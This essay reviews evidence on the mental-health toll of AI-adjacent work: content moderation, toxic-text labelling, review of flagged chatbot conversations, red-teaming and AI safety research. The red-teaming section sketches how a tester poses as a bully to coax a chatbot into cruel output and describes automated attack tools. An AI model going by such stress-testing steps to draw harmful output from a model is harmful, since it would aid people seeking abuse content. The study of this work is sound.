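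Moderators with daily exposure may also differ in other ways. The queues with the most harmful material might have tighter quotas or less experienced supervisors. The open survey didn't ask about employers, so some of its respondents may have been distressed by low pay or insecure contracts.

People who leave are also missing from the data. The open survey found no link between time in the role and distress. Moderators may adapt, but it is equally possible that those who were struggling had resigned. One moderator told Spence and colleagues that turnover was always higher in teams with more problematic content, which fits the second explanation.

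In the company survey, 89 of the 160 moderators had moved from customer support, and half of these said their wellbeing had improved. This doesn't fit the picture of moderation as an unusually harmful job. Spence and DeMarco did not expect it and suggest that the company's tailored support for moderators might explain it. The survey covered only people who had stayed and relied on their memory of how they used to feel, so the result is weak evidence that moderation is good for anyone. It is still a reminder that jobs without disturbing content can also harm wellbeing.

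Intrusive images and avoidance are better evidence that the material itself causes harm than survey scores for general distress are. Low mood could come from a quota, a divorce or a long commute, but other explanations are much harder to find when a woman with no psychiatric history sees images from her work in her mind and becomes terrified for her child. Nobody knows how much of the distress in either survey would remain if the same people did the same job, with the same quotas and pay, on harmless material.

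### Data labellers who read toxic text

Before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI needed a way to stop its models producing violent or sexually abusive text. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that workers in Kenya did part of this job for the outsourcing company Sama. They read snippets of text and sorted them by type of toxicity.

The TIME reporter behind the investigation told CJR, in *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*, that all the workers he spoke to had described the job as traumatic. He said it took him a while to understand how traumatic it could be because he was used to talking to Facebook moderators who view videos and images. According to Tech Worker Community Africa's *Recent Highlights & Global Press*, the *Wall Street Journal* also interviewed Kenyan contractors who said that screening descriptions of violence and sexual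 abuse for ChatGPT had traumatised them.

These accounts are good evidence that reading toxic text for a living can seriously distress people. They can't show how many labellers it harms or which disorders they develop. Reporters don't choose interviewees at random, the two news organisations may have spoken to some of the same people, and "traumatic" in an interview is not a diagnosis. Pay of less than $2 an hour also causes strain, and interviews can't separate its effects from those of the text.

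The findings on moderators apply more closely to some labelling tasks than to others. A labeller who watches hundreds of violent videos a day does almost the same work as a moderator, so it is reasonable to expect similar symptoms and to give the same protection. The inference is weaker for labellers who read text. Reading may be easier than watching because the labeller has no footage to remember, or it may be nearly as bad because a reader often has to picture a scene to decide how to label it. Giving the same questionnaire to text labellers and video moderators at one company would help to settle this.

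Labellers may also find it harder than moderators to get help. According to OSHwiki, an online encyclopaedia from the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work, most labelling is done in low-wage regions such as East Africa, India and the Philippines. A worker there who develops the same symptoms as the woman in Barcelona may not be able to afford a psychiatrist.

### The people who read ChatGPT conversations

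Even less is known about people who review conversations that ChatGPT's systems have flagged as dangerous. A Pulitzer Center report describes a tiny group at OpenAI that searches millions of messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content. The former reviewer who compared the job to reading diaries appears there as Sarah. The report is good evidence of what reviewers read and how far behind they are, but it doesn't measure their symptoms, and one former employee's account can't represent the experience of a whole team.

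The same gap exists for the much larger number of contractors who read conversations to improve OpenAI's models. The leaked documents that Cox saw show what these contractors may have to read, but not whether it harms them. Most of what they read is probably harmless, so moderators who see harmful material every day are a poor comparison unless the contractors' employer regularly assigns them disturbing chats.

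The comparison with moderators is more useful for reviewers of flagged chats. They also read about violence and despair every day, so they could plausibly develop intrusive thoughts, poor sleep and a darker view of other people. Two of the workplace conditions in the open survey may also be worse for them. Moderators who felt bad about taking breaks were more distressed, and chat reviewers must find it hard to take a break without worrying when the next message in the queue might come from someone in danger. Distress was lower among moderators who heard how their work helped users, but a chat reviewer may never learn what happened to the person after the case was closed.

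A chat reviewer may have a chance to change what happens to the person whose chat they are reading, and the surveys of moderators cover nothing closely equivalent. That chance could make the work more meaningful than moderation, or much more painful when the review comes too late.

A company should give chat reviewers who read disturbing conversations every day at least the protection it gives moderators with daily exposure, and it doesn't need to wait for a survey of chat reviewers to do so. This protection should cover contractors, who may not have access to the company's own health services.

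## Red-teamers who must act as the attacker

Red-teamers have to produce the material they work with, while moderators, labellers and chat reviewers respond to material that other people have made or asked for. Most of what researchers know about the effects of this work on red-teamers comes from about two dozen interviews, a survey that included nine red-teamers, and a few short wellbeing questionnaires. This is enough to identify the likely harms but not to estimate how common they are.

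### One cycle of interactional labour

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new chatbot would help a teenager bully a classmate. The red-teamer takes on the role of the bully, working out what he wants, how he talks and what he finds funny. She imagines what his messages could do to a 13-year-old girl. Then she talks to the model as he would until it refuses or writes something cruel. She copies anything cruel into a report, rates how harmful it is and explains how she got it. Then she starts again with a different victim or a newer version of the model.

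In their paper on this interactional labour, Pendse and colleagues compare each stage of the cycle with an older profession. Playing the bully resembles acting, and actors who played depressed or dying patients for medical trainees began to have similar symptoms in their own lives. Therapists, like red-teamers, have to think about harm all day, and can lose compassion when the suffering never seems to end. Conflict photographers have to look closely at a terrible scene to record it, as red-teamers do when they write their reports. Red-teaming most resembles content moderation in its repetition.

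Red-teaming differs from content moderation mainly in who is responsible for the material. A moderator who removes a racist post can put all the blame on whoever wrote it. When a red-teamer gets a model to produce a racist speech, she has done her job well, but the speech exists because she asked for it. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about themselves.

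In other ways, red-teaming should be easier to bear than content moderation. The victim in a red-teamer's conversation is usually imaginary, while the child in a moderator's video may be real. Unlike moderators, red-teamers also know roughly what they will see next.

Red-teamers can find it hard to forget what they see even when the victims are imaginary. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong described their own red-teaming in the *Boston Globe* in January 2024, in an account that Pendse and colleagues quote. They wrote that the work takes "a deep emotional toll" and that they expected to remember for far too long one image of a dead face hanging by its hair from someone's hand. At DEF CON later that year, four red-teamers from Meta asked their audience to "be kind to your red teams!"

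Pendse and colleagues collected no new data. They argue from these professions, from earlier accounts by red-teamers, and from research on people who take part in real harm, such as soldiers who have killed. They also repeat the mistaken figure of 93.1 per cent for distress among moderators. Comparing a new job with older ones is a sensible way to guess at its hazards, but these comparisons may exaggerate the danger, because red-teamers have not killed a real person, as those soldiers have, or been in a real war, as the photographers have.

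### Electric shocks for a virtual stranger

Pendse and colleagues point to a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment to explain why attacking a victim who doesn't exist can upset people. In the original experiment, at Yale University in the 1960s, Milgram, a psychologist, told participants to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The stranger was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know this. In one version, 26 of the 40 participants went all the way to 450 volts, and almost everyone showed signs of distress.

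Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, replaced the actor with a computer-generated woman. All 34 participants knew she wasn't real. They sat among large screens that displayed her in three dimensions and read out words for her to match. Each time she answered wrongly, which happened 20 times in about ten minutes, they turned up a dial and pressed a button.

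Twenty-three participants could see and hear her throughout. She showed more and more discomfort, protested that she had never agreed to this and demanded to stop. Near the end her head slumped forward and she stopped responding. The other 11 participants met her for a few seconds before a partition hid her. After that, her answers appeared as text and she never protested.

| Result | Saw and heard her | Text only |
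|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 11 |
| Gave all 20 shocks | 17 | 11 |
| Wanted to stop early | 12 | 1 |
| Average heart rate before the test (beats per minute) | 70 | 78 |
| At the start of the test | 74 | 82 |
| At the end of the test | 78 | 79 |
| Typical wait before a shock when she first fell silent near the end | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Repeated the question at that point | 8 | 0 |

The most striking result is that participants waited when she was silent. The instructions told them to treat silence as a wrong answer, so they had no reason to wait 23 seconds or to ask again unless they were at least partly worried about her. Two people stressed the correct answer as they read it out, to help her. Some said afterwards that they could continue only by reminding themselves that nothing was really happening. Five of the 12 who wanted to stop knew Milgram's study well, which may have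 influenced them, although Slater and colleagues found no significant effect of this knowledge.

So people can find it stressful to hurt someone they know to be imaginary. The evidence is good for red-teamers who test realistic voices, images or video, but much weaker for those who type. Pendse and colleagues point out that even the text group showed signs of stress compared with its baseline. But that group's average heart rate rose by only about four beats per minute at the start, and had mostly fallen back by the end, when the shocks were strongest. The group also reported no significant increase in symptoms such as sweating or trembling. Nervousness about a new task, reading aloud and hearing the shock machine buzz could explain most of the measured changes.

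The text condition isn't a perfect model of red-teaming either. The hidden woman never complained, so, as Slater and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows whether typed pleas would have upset people. A chatbot does reply, sometimes at length and in vivid detail. But a red-teamer usually asks the model to help harm a third person who never appears, so she writes about harm she won't carry out and doesn't see anyone react to it.

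The experiment also can't show whether the stress lasts. Afterwards, the woman reappeared and said "Nothing happened, I'm fine", and the researchers checked everyone for ill effects. To learn about lasting harm, researchers have to ask people who have done this work for months.

### Red-teamers in the AURA study

Zhang and colleagues ran their AURA study in the summer of 2023. They distributed a survey through technology companies and contractors, and interviewed 22 people for an hour each, seven of whom did red-teaming. They then wrote a set of recommendations and showed it to 14 people in two workshops.

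The workers described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts, hypervigilance (constant watchfulness for danger) and moral injury, some of which lasted long after the exposure. One red-teamer had to read white supremacist blogs, absorb the language used there, and bring it back to the team. Another liked working from a prepared list of prompts because it was reassuring to think "okay, I didn't come up with this". A model's answer to a prepared prompt can be just as nasty, so the relief probably came from not having written the prompt. This is only one person's remark, but it fits the idea that writing the prompts causes some of the distress.

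The same interviewee said that a team of only white men will miss things, but a tester from a group that the model insults has to read offensive material about herself again and again. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) likewise warns against using the insights of such testers without giving them adequate protection and recognition.

The survey results were less alarming than the interviews. On average, respondents rated their sleep between "fair" and "good", and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. Sleep was worse among people with longer exposure, especially those who worked for many hours without a break from the material. The correlation between unbroken hours and worse sleep was 0.43, so these hours could account for about 18 per cent of the variation in sleep.

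These figures cover all 67 respondents, most of whom did no red-teaming. The median stretch of exposure for the whole sample was three and a half hours. The red-teamers' stretches were typically less than half that, so they may sleep better than the others, but nine red-teamers are too few to check this. The effects of red-teaming are also hard to separate from those of other work, such as moderation, because only four of the nine, and only one of the seven interviewed, did only red-teaming.

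Five of the nine had used professional support such as therapy, compared with 72 per cent of all respondents. Zhang and colleagues suggest the rate is lower partly because the role is so new. One interviewee did not feel affected enough to join the support services, and another said wellbeing sessions "are not for vendors", meaning contractors. Some also worried about the future. A red-teamer whose team was already overbooked described constant pressure from the number of new features to review.

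Zhang and colleagues make eight recommendations, in four groups:

- in recruitment, tell applicants about the psychological effects of the work, and keep training people after they start;
- in tools, let workers adjust what they see, and act on their feedback;
- in wellbeing, offer flexible support and help colleagues get to know each other;
- in retention, show workers the good they have done, and give them a career path.

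The workshop participants mostly liked these ideas but worried about how employers would carry them out. One said that attending a career event would take time away from the production hours their employer judged them on. The study did not test whether any of the recommendations reduces distress.

When workshop participants discussed which problems were real, moral injury was among the three they agreed with least. This is weak evidence that red-teaming doesn't trouble people's consciences, because the workshops were mainly for moderators, labellers and designers. Only one participant described themselves as an AI tester, and that person was a volunteer.

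### Seventeen practitioners in China

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports how 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work closely with it described their jobs. The participants included company employees, contractors, a product manager and university researchers. Their average age was 26, more than half had under a year's experience, and only two were women.

Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. Workers relied on each other or kept quiet. One worker said that managers might give some guidance in meetings but that "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". Another blamed himself for adding to his colleagues' distress. Red-teamers who show a disturbing result to their team for help or confirmation expose their colleagues to it, so informal support can also spread harm.

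Red-teamers also had little power. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. One tester said his boss had hinted that the testers should not be too harsh on the defenders. A moderator who finds something terrible has at least done what the company wanted, whereas these red-teamers could spend a week producing unpleasant material and then be resented by their colleagues for succeeding.

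One of the two women told Ren and colleagues that her team was mostly men when she joined. A male colleague who had already resigned had told her that looking at AI-generated pornography affected his sex life, and a manager agreed that such work could damage men's health. Over time, managers gave all the pornography testing to women, whom they saw as more stable and less likely to quit.

Ren and colleagues treat this as part of a wider pattern in which unpleasant work goes to people with little authority. The case rests on one person's account, some of it second-hand. But if she is right, the managers recognised a hazard and moved it to other people instead of reducing it. Women may have stayed in the job because they had fewer alternatives, so their staying doesn't show that it did them no harm. Managers can check for the same pattern by recording the sex, seniority and contract type of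 the people who test the worst categories of content.

Ren and colleagues also conclude that red-teaming generative AI carries more severe psychological risks than red-teaming ordinary software. This is plausible because generative AI can produce disturbing content, such as descriptions of torture, that ordinary software doesn't. But they did not measure anyone's symptoms or interview software testers for comparison, so they can't establish from their interviews how large the difference is.

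### Why Anthropic's crowdworkers enjoyed it

The most positive account of red-teaming comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe 38,961 conversations in which 324 US crowdworkers tried to make a chatbot behave badly. The researchers report that the crowdworkers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions.

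The published mood scores in Ganguli and colleagues' study come from 15 reviewers who read and rated finished conversations, although Pendse and colleagues describe it as a study that measured red-teamers' wellbeing. The reviewers filled in a questionnaire 49 times between them, rating ten feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The averages were 0.31 for upset, 0.24 each for ashamed, nervous and afraid, and 0.16 for hostile. Positive feelings were stronger but still below the midpoint of the scale, at 1.73 for attentive, 1.33 for active, 1.02 for alert, 0.98 for determined and 0.92 for inspired. For the people who attacked the model, Ganguli and colleagues give only a general impression from surveys and informal feedback.

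A low average can hide a few people in serious distress. If 45 of the 49 responses had given a 0 for upset, three had given a 4 and one had given a 3, the average would still be 0.31. The questionnaire was also optional, and it arrived through a chat channel run by the researchers who assigned the work. One reviewer wrote "Happy to do more of these", which may have been sincere, but the reviewer also had a financial reason to say so to the people assigning paid tasks.

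Still, there is no reason to think that the crowdworkers were hiding distress. Their conditions were much better than those of many professional red-teamers. For one thing, most of them did little red-teaming. About 50 people produced roughly 80 per cent of the conversations, and the others averaged fewer than 30 conversations each, or about three hours' work. Even the 50 busiest averaged at most about 62 hours over a project that lasted up to eight months. At 15 hours a week, the typical exposure in Zhang and colleagues' survey, a red-teamer would pass that total in just over four weeks.

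The crowdworkers had also chosen the task, and could stop after any set of five conversations. They received clear warnings and picked their own topics, with advice to stay within their tolerance for risk. Child abuse, self-harm and sexual exploitation were among the less common topics in a sample of 1,000 conversations. The freedom to choose topics may be the most important difference between crowdworkers and professional red-teamers. A crowdworker who has survived an assault can write about tax fraud instead, but a professional team has to make sure that someone tests for sexual violence.

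Most attackers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, which came to at least California's minimum wage of $15 an hour. The reviewers earned at least $20 an hour, had no quota, and could preview a conversation and skip it. The mood scores come from the reviewers, who were the better protected group.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) did survey the attackers, who were crowdworkers in the United Kingdom trying to make DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow break its rules. They reported in only 12 of 533 surveys (2.3 per cent) that the task had harmed their wellbeing more than similar work without harmful language. People who read the conversations and judged whether Sparrow had broken a rule reported this in 13 of 209 surveys (6.2 per cent).

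The readers seem to have been affected more than the attackers, which is the opposite of what one would expect if creating harmful material were worse than reviewing it. One likely reason is that attackers could turn down a topic in advance, while readers saw a conversation before deciding whether to skip it. Many of the attackers' tasks were also mild, because Sparrow's rules covered things like not pretending to have a body. In pilot tests, 106 of 120 people did not think they had seen any harmful language.

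The task was short and mostly harmless, but one attacker still wrote, "I do feel bad for some of the negative things I said", and added that they did not believe them. The researchers then changed the instructions to say they understood that attackers did not believe what they wrote.

Reading can be much worse when the material is reliably unpleasant. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), 62.3 per cent of the people who rated toxic text said that it had affected their wellbeing more than similar tasks without it, and nearly half of these said "much more". This result isn't directly comparable with Sparrow's, because it uses each person's most negative answer, while the Sparrow figures count every survey separately. But a manager should not assume that rating outputs is safer for a red-teamer than writing prompts.

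### What automation leaves for people to do

Companies increasingly use AI models to attack other AI models, partly to protect human red-teamers. According to *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), automated attacks provide broader coverage but lack the sense of context and ethical reasoning needed to identify real-world harm, so researchers are looking for ways to combine them with human testing. Of 15 red-teamers in Ren and colleagues' interviews, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available.

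Pendse and colleagues predict that automation could make the remaining human work more disturbing. Automated attackers are best at the kinds of harm common in their training data, which would leave people with the strange and extreme cases. Red-teamers might then see fewer harmful outputs but find each one harder to forget.

Red-teamers may also spend more of their time directing software. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes a tool in which a red-teamer writes a profile of an imaginary user and an AI model uses it to vary the test prompts. Eleven red-teamers thought aloud as they tried it. They were more reluctant to make the content more harmful when they had written the profile as "I" than as "he" or "she". The finding suggests that the role can feel personal even when a machine writes many of the prompts, although the sessions were short and reluctance is not the same as distress.

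Nobody seems to have measured red-teamers' distress before and after their team adopted automated testing. Even basic research on how the risk to red-teamers varies with the severity of the content is limited, according to *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. A team that introduces automated attacks should therefore record both the hours and the severity of the remaining human work, because halving someone's hours may not help if all the content they still handle involves child abuse.

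## Safety researchers and evaluators who fear a catastrophe

The main hazard for safety researchers and evaluators is the belief that the technology they study could kill everyone or take away people's control over their own future. They rarely have to write as a bully or watch footage of a child being hurt. Giving them milder tasks, as a manager can do for a content moderator, wouldn't remove that belief.

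The evidence on how this fear affects people is limited. It comes mainly from a small 2026 survey, an older survey from Australia and New Zealand, a newspaper report about one institute, and a few therapists' observations.

### Plenty of strain, few disorders

Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychological tests and tools, surveyed people who work on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and the growth of effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways to do good. Its founder, Spencer Greenberg, described the results in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers in these fields. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

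Respondents chose the psychological problems they had faced in their work from a list. The median respondent chose six.

| Problem | Share who reported it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough for the job) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Depression or hopelessness | 29% |
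| Relationship difficulties connected to work | 28% |
| Fear of death (their own or other people's) | 22% |

Forty-five per cent had at least considered cutting back or leaving because of these problems. Yet Greenberg says very few respondents seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depressive disorder.

These findings are compatible because someone can be anxious about work most evenings without having generalised anxiety disorder. A clinician would diagnose the disorder only if the worry covered several parts of life, was hard to control, had lasted at least six months and caused serious distress or disruption. Most of these respondents seem instead to have chronic strain, where they still function but can't rest properly.

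The percentages are rough. If 60 people answered the question about switching off, the true rate among similar people could plausibly be from 55 to 78 per cent. As with the open survey of moderators, people who struggle may have been more likely to answer, while those who became seriously ill and left the field were less likely to take part.

"Burnout" is especially hard to interpret. Greenberg points out that people use the word for anything from a loss of motivation to feeling too stressed to function, so the 59 per cent can't all have burnout in the World Health Organization's sense. The figures also combine people working on different causes, so an animal welfare campaigner who can't stop thinking about slaughterhouses counts towards the 68 per cent just as an AI researcher who can't stop thinking about extinction does.

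Hopelessness and fear of death, the problems most closely tied to catastrophe, were among the least common. The most common problems would be familiar to many junior lawyers and doctors.

### Sick leave at the AI Security Institute

On 22 September 2026 the *Financial Times* published an article headlined "AI staff complain of mental toll over fears of threat to society". According to Lee Won-ji's account of it in South Korea's *Electronic Times* (2026), several staff at the UK's AI Security Institute had taken leave or received professional counselling because of mental health difficulties. Four people familiar with the matter linked this to intense testing before new model releases and to AI spreading and improving faster than expected.

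Having four sources makes the report more credible, but they may not include anyone who took leave, and colleagues can be wrong about why someone is ill. The institute (AISI) also has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, operations and strategy teams. If "several" means five people, that is a small share of the workforce, and many organisations of that size have a few people off with stress at any time. So the report can't show that testing AI models is worse for people than other demanding government work.

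This evidence is still useful, because almost everything else about the hazards to evaluators is inferred from the nature of the job. The sources also describe two different problems, time pressure and fear. A company that gave the institute a model three weeks earlier would relieve the pressure of testing it before release, but would not help an evaluator who is frightened by what the model can do.

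The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic, told the BBC that people still working there were frightened too. Coxon knew these people, but fear is not an illness, and someone who leaves a company because of its dangers is likely to remember best the colleagues who agreed with him.

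### A threat that never ends

Fear prepares people to act and usually subsides once the danger has passed, as it does for a driver who brakes to avoid a lorry. A researcher who fears AI doesn't get that relief, because the danger may be years away and nobody will announce that it is over. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg for 80,000 Hours, had spoken to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. They described clients in a constant, low-grade state of emergency.

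People who fear a catastrophe often start to check the news. They want to know at once when a new model comes out, a well-known researcher says that dangerous AI is closer than he thought, or a bill to regulate AI fails. Watching a danger approach feels safer than looking away. In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, the psychotherapist Igor Ivanov gives disguised examples from his work with people in the field. One is Chang, a scientist at an AI lab who constantly checks what AI safety influencers post on Twitter and has a tattoo of a paperclip, a reference to a thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips.

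So much contact with a frightening subject may not make it less frightening, even though people with a phobia of spiders become less afraid as they gradually learn to hold one. Greenberg explains why with the example of a friend who flies regularly but is still terrified of flying. The friend studies the weather reports before every trip and flies only if the forecast is perfect, so each safe landing teaches him only that flying is safe if he checks the weather obsessively.

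A researcher who reads AI news until midnight may similarly learn that she can cope only as long as she keeps checking. The comparison is imperfect because flying is very safe, while nobody knows how safe advanced AI will be. But checking the news for a fifth time doesn't make AI safer. Greenberg guesses that at least 97 per cent of the time, an article only reminds its reader of a danger she already knew about. Safety researchers have to follow some of this news for work, so they can't give it up altogether, and they can easily describe a compulsion as keeping up with the field.

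Guilt about resting makes it harder for people to stop feeling that they are in an emergency. If an hour of work might slightly reduce the risk of human extinction, almost nothing else seems important enough to justify stopping. One respondent to the Clearer Thinking survey wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough". People can apply the same reasoning first to evenings, then to holidays, and then to decisions about whether to have children or save for retirement.

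The reasoning is flawed even for someone who cares only about reducing the risk, because it assumes that the eleventh hour of a working day is as useful as the third and doesn't reduce what they can do the next day. In practice, some people work frantically until they crash. Another respondent described alternating between frantic, anxious work and deep burnout with procrastination.

Guilt can have sources other than concern for humanity. Rodriguez says hers comes partly from wanting her colleagues to admire how hard she works, and partly from a sense that she might be one of the few people who can make a difference. This kind of guilt could occur in any field where people admire long hours, but believing the world is in danger makes it much easier to justify.

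All of this is plausible, but the evidence is limited to therapists' observations, a few written answers and one interview. Nobody seems to have followed safety researchers over time to see whether constant news checking comes before chronic strain or is one of its first symptoms.

### The same people at work and at home

In the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety organisations are based, a researcher can discuss AI with colleagues over lunch, go to a party full of people from the field, and return to a house where everyone works on AI. When Greenberg visited from New York, he was shocked by how hard it could be to talk about anything else. Many respondents to his survey advised newcomers to keep up friendships outside the field.

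This overlap may make people with unusual careers feel much less lonely, because those around them understand why they chose the work, and it can make collaboration easier. But it also removes most of the usual signals that work is over. A participant in a summer residency at Constellation, a shared office for AI safety groups in the Bay Area, described another resident who burned out within weeks and moved back towards a more conventional career. Workload did not seem to be the only cause. The resident already had trouble separating work from the rest of life, and the people around them talked about AI all day and all evening.

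Disagreements can also do more harm when the same people are someone's colleagues, housemates and friends. Therapists told Rodriguez that some clients could no longer relate to close friends who disagreed with them about AI, for example about whether it is acceptable to do safety work at a company that builds the most advanced models. Such disagreements are more serious than differences of opinion about employers in most jobs, because one friend may believe that the other is helping to bring about a disaster. Someone who leaves the field after such an argument could lose her job, her housemates and most of her friends in the same month.

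People outside the field may be no easier to talk to. The therapists' clients felt that strangers, friends and relatives saw them as alarmist, or even as members of a cult. Greenberg thinks researchers can often get sympathy from people who disagree with them if they talk about how the work makes them feel instead of trying to win the argument about AI. This seems sensible, though Rodriguez doubted it would work with some of her own friends and relatives.

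In a 2024 survey of AI safety workers in Australia and New Zealand, about two thirds of respondents said they felt lonely or disconnected sometimes or often. The survey's organiser had first interviewed 35 people in technical research and governance for about an hour each, and used their answers to list 15 barriers to their work and two symptoms of poor mental health. Respondents rated how often they had each symptom, from "never" to "always".

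The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because many people with good jobs and happy families would also answer "sometimes". It also isn't comparable with the 32 per cent in the Clearer Thinking survey, where people ticked loneliness only if they considered it a problem connected to their work. Still, researchers can be isolated for opposite reasons. Someone in Melbourne may have hardly any colleagues nearby (the organiser considered opening shared offices there and in Sydney), while a researcher in the Bay Area may have hundreds but need friends outside the field.

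### Two very different views of the danger

People who lead the AI safety field are far more worried about catastrophe than most AI researchers seem to be. In February 2026, organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. The median answer among the 59 who agreed to share their responses was 25 per cent, and the mean was 34 per cent. Nine people put the risk at 70 per cent or higher.

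O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report a much larger survey. In June and July 2024 they emailed almost 100,000 people who had written papers on AI, and analysed 4,260 responses. One question was, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4 per cent of answers mentioned existential risk, while 10.6 per cent mentioned malicious use and 8.8 per cent misinformation. Keeping AI under control or in line with human values came up in 4 per cent, so at most 7.4 per cent of answers mentioned either this or existential risk. Of these researchers, 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or roughly equalled its risks.

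The 25 per cent and 3.4 per cent figures measure different things. The first is how likely people think a disaster is, and the second is the share of people who name that disaster as their greatest worry. A researcher could believe there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction and still answer "misinformation", because it is already happening. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers included a question closer to the one at the summit, about AI causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5 per cent. That is a fifth of the leaders' figure, but it does not suggest that the other researchers saw no danger. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as if they could predict the future.

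Neither group is a neutral sample. The summit's organisers invited people who work on existential risk, most of whom presumably chose that work because they already thought the risk was high. Some of them also said they considered extinction much less likely than disempowerment. Only about 5 per cent of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and more than three quarters of the final sample worked in universities or research organisations. They answered in mid-2024, and some have probably changed their minds because AI has advanced so much since then.

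Nobody has shown that a higher estimate of the risk makes people more distressed. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 per cent may lose more sleep over it than someone who puts it at 50 per cent. But the difference in beliefs between safety researchers and other AI researchers helps to explain why safety researchers feel isolated even within their own profession. An evaluator who tells other AI researchers what frightens her most may find that few of them would name the same thing.

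### When a therapist asks for the evidence

Cognitive behavioural therapy, one of the most common treatments for anxiety, often has clients weigh the evidence for a frightening thought. Greenberg gives the example of someone whose friend hasn't replied to a text and who thinks, "Maybe my friend doesn't like me anymore." The therapist asks for the evidence on both sides, and the client remembers that the friend is often slow to reply and invited her to dinner last week. The thought now seems much less likely, and she feels better.

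A safety researcher who does this exercise may have already studied the evidence for years. She can list the arguments against her view, name the people who make them, and explain why she isn't convinced. If the therapist treats her fear as a symptom, she may conclude that nobody can help her. Ivanov gives another disguised example, Bella, who had recently become interested in AI safety. Her therapist treated her fear of AI as irrational, which made her more anxious because even her therapist did not understand her.

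The exercise could fail even if the therapist won the argument. Suppose a client believes AI has a 25 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the therapist persuades her that 5 per cent is more reasonable. She would still have a one in 20 chance of a catastrophe to worry about. The same drop would be a great relief if her fear were about a text message, because the worst outcome would be losing one friend.

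A therapist also can't look up the right answer. At the summit, people who think about the question professionally put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent. This doesn't mean that the therapist should agree with whatever number the client gives, and Greenberg argues that anyone who is certain of disaster is overconfident.

Some of the client's other thoughts are much easier to test. She may believe that she can't take a weekend off without letting humanity down, or that she will miss something vital if she doesn't read the news before bed. The therapist doesn't need to know anything about AI to ask what happened the last time she took a break.

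Another approach is to ask how much fear would be useful. Greenberg borrows a thought experiment from David Burns, a psychiatrist who helped to popularise cognitive behavioural therapy, in which the client imagines a dial that controls the strength of an emotion. Burns found that some patients resisted treatment because they thought the therapist wanted to turn their fear down to zero. Rodriguez had just said that intense fear seemed proportionate to the danger when Greenberg asked where she would set the dial. She answered that she would turn it far down but not all the way, though she had not changed her mind about the risk. One podcast conversation doesn't test a treatment, but it shows how someone can discuss a fear without first settling whether it is justified.

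### The stakes or the job market

People in the field disagree about why so many of them struggle. The obvious explanation is that they spend their days thinking about the end of the world. A senior programme manager who has worked with many of them suggested that burnout can be common even among those who don't work the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to stop thinking about work.

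Sceptics answer that the same problems are common among young academics, few of whom think human survival depends on their research. They also point out that it is more flattering to attribute exhaustion to the unique importance of one's work than to a disorganised manager or a contract that ends soon.

The academic figures in this argument come partly from two *Nature* surveys, one of 6,320 PhD students in 2019 and a later one of about 7,600 postdocs, who are researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate. Others come from a meta-analysis of studies of PhD students' mental health, including nine on anxiety with 15,626 students in total. The rest come from two smaller studies, one of imposter feelings among 302 Australian PhD students and one of loneliness among 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin.

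| Problem | Clearer Thinking survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | 68% had difficulty switching off | 78% of PhD students ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter feelings | 60% | 42% of Australian PhD students had them frequently |
| Anxiety | 54% reported anxiety or worry | 17% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
| Depression | 29% reported depression or hopelessness | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
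| Loneliness | 32% | 24% of doctoral researchers in Berlin were severely or very severely lonely |
| Leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns |

The figures in each row are not directly comparable. Anxiety seems to be three times as common among people who work on global problems as among PhD students, but the first group only had to tick a box, while the students had to score above a clinical threshold. If very few of Greenberg's respondents had a disorder, as he says, they may be in better mental health than the students. The Berlin study took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people were unusually lonely. The question to postdocs was about leaving, so their 51 per cent excludes people who had only thought about shorter hours and is, if anything, more worrying than the 45 per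 cent.

The comparison shows that ambitious young people in insecure jobs can have rates like these without fearing a catastrophe, but it doesn't rule out fear as a cause among safety researchers. If safety researchers have better pay and more secure jobs than postdocs, they should be less distressed, so similar rates would mean that something else is adding to their distress.

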